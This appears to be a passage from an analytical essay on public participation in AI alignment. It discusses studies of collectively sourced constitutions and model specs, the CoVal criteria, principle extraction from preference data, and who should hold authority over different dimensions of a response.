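The researchers turned the selected statements into instructions and trained two models that differed only in their constitutions. About half of the ideas in the public's constitution overlapped with those in Anthropic's. The public's constitution emphasized objectivity more and included a principle about adapting to people with disabilities, which Anthropic's lacked. The disability principle supports the argument that outsiders can notice things developers miss, although it needed broad support to be included.

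The two models performed about equally well on language, mathematics and helpfulness, but the public's model showed less social bias in all nine categories tested. Raters also saw a small difference in how harmful the models were, but Huang and colleagues label the measure harmlessness in the text and harmfulness in a table, so it isn't clear which model did better.

The public's model was also 2 to 3 percentage points worse than Anthropic's at reflecting Americans' political opinions, across the political spectrum. The researchers think this is because the public's model more often declined to give an opinion, in line with the public's request for impartiality. Public participation can therefore reduce distributional pluralism while giving people what they asked for.

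The researchers kept many decisions for themselves, including whom to ask, which statements to remove and where to set the cut-off. They chose a cut-off of 0.723 because it gave the public's constitution 95 ideas, the same number as Anthropic's. They also removed "The AI should report illegal activity" because a constitution alone couldn't give the model that ability. Neither the public nor the researchers had said which principle should take priority when two conflicted, so the choice was left to the model.

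The high level of agreement may also be misleading. Almost anyone can support "AI should be respectful", and Huang and colleagues acknowledge that people who agree on a principle may disagree about how to apply it.

### OpenAI's collective alignment study

A developer can ask people to judge particular responses to see how they would apply such principles. In OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025), about 1,000 people in 19 countries each reviewed 5 to 20 prompts on subjects where values differ. They ranked four responses to each prompt, explained their choices, rated criteria for a good response, and wrote their own. About a third lived in the United States, and all could read English.

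OpenAI then had a reasoning model rank the same responses according to its model spec. Participants agreed with this ranking about 80 per cent of the time. OpenAI hadn't asked them to read the spec, so this figure doesn't show how much of it they endorsed. OpenAI notes that the reasoning model had earlier been trained on data about human preferences, which probably influenced how it read the spec. The model might have agreed with participants fairly often without the spec, so it would have been useful to have it rank the responses without the spec for comparison.

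The disagreements were concentrated in political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories. OpenAI tried two ways of turning them into proposed changes. In one, a reasoning model suggested changes and tested whether they would raise agreement with participants. In the other, a researcher read the responses and drafted changes. The researcher noticed that participants would want the assistant to recognise indirect signs of suicidal intent, a preference the automated method had missed.

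OpenAI's internal reviewers then decided what to do with the proposals, considering the company's safety policy, its product plans, and risks that participants hadn't been asked to weigh, such as mass political manipulation. OpenAI adopted some of the changes, deferred some to later work, and set others aside for reasons of principle or feasibility. It says it is less likely to adopt changes to the higher-level rules in its spec.

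In Coyne's terms, the participants gave evidence but had no authority. OpenAI chose the prompts, interpreted the answers and could reject any proposal. It was fairly open about this, so it would be unfair to accuse it of misattribution. It also acknowledged that a highly automated process may not provide enough legitimacy, and that it hadn't asked participants whether the final proposals reflected their views. Asking them would have taken little effort and given them more influence.

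OpenAI later released the participants' criteria. *CoVal* (Hitzig, Gordon and colleagues, 2026) presents a full version with about 15 criteria per prompt and a core version with up to four. For a question about whether a universal basic income would help the American economy, the full version includes criteria for taking a clear side and for presenting both sides. The core version keeps only the latter, because its criteria have to be popular and compatible with one another.

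In a follow-up study with 982 people, the core and full versions each gave the higher score to a participant's preferred response a little over 60 per cent of the time. The core version matched the crowd's overall ranking for 76 per cent of pairs, and the full version for 75 per cent. The shorter list therefore predicts the crowd's preferences about as well, but the test gives little information about what dissenting participants lose. Hitzig and colleagues say that the core version often reflects the dominant perspectives among participants.

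### Extracting principles from preferences

People often choose between responses without being able to state a rule. Inverse Constitutional AI, which Findeis and colleagues introduced in 2024, therefore uses a language model to extract principles from people's annotations, as Coyne explains. The developer can then read and edit a short list of principles instead of searching through thousands of labels.

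The extracted principles describe what raters did, which may differ from what they would endorse. Suppose raters usually choose the longer of two responses about the voting age. "Choose the more thorough response" and "choose the longer response" may fit their choices equally well. Raters would probably accept the first as a reason but might be embarrassed by the second. Unless the developer asks the raters, she will have to choose between the two principles herself.

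Extracting principles also doesn't settle disagreements among raters. If 60 per cent of raters want both sides of political questions and 40 per cent want a direct answer, the single principle that best predicts the labels will favour the majority. The developer could extract a separate list of principles from each group, but she would then have to decide which list applies to which user.

### Choosing a role for each dimension

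Coyne recommends dividing the qualities of a response into separate dimensions and choosing a role for each. A developer might then collect several sets of labels from different people with different instructions. His choice of role depends mainly on what could make an answer correct:

- **Factual accuracy:** People with relevant knowledge give evidence, because the answer doesn't depend on anyone's opinion.
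- **Offensiveness:** The community gives evidence about its own standards.
- **Style:** Raters extend the designers' judgment, perhaps with some evidence about what customers like. The designers have a right to decide how their product sounds.
- **Political controversy:** Representatives of the public exercise authority, because reasonable people disagree and the decision affects everyone.

This would avoid some of the confusion caused by asking one group of raters which response is "better". Even helpfulness combines several qualities, including correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity, and a developer may want different people to judge each. Coyne's advice on style is less convincing as a guide to making a good assistant. A developer may be entitled to choose an excited tone, but she can only find out whether users enjoy it by asking them.

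She also has to decide how to combine the separate sets of labels. If the public wants a direct answer about the voting age and experts say the evidence is too weak to support one, she has to decide which matters more. Coyne replies that designers of ordinary projects already make such trade-offs implicitly, and that they can use his three roles to decide who should settle them. That makes the decision more visible, but somebody still has to choose the role.

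The same difficulty arises when she sorts questions into dimensions. Coyne's example of political controversy is whether an assistant should say who won the 2020 American presidential election or refuse to answer. He accepts that the question has a factual answer, but would let the public decide whether the assistant should refuse. Another developer could treat the question as a matter of factual accuracy and ask experts instead. Under Coyne's proposal, whoever sorts the questions has considerable power over the answers and will usually work for the developer.
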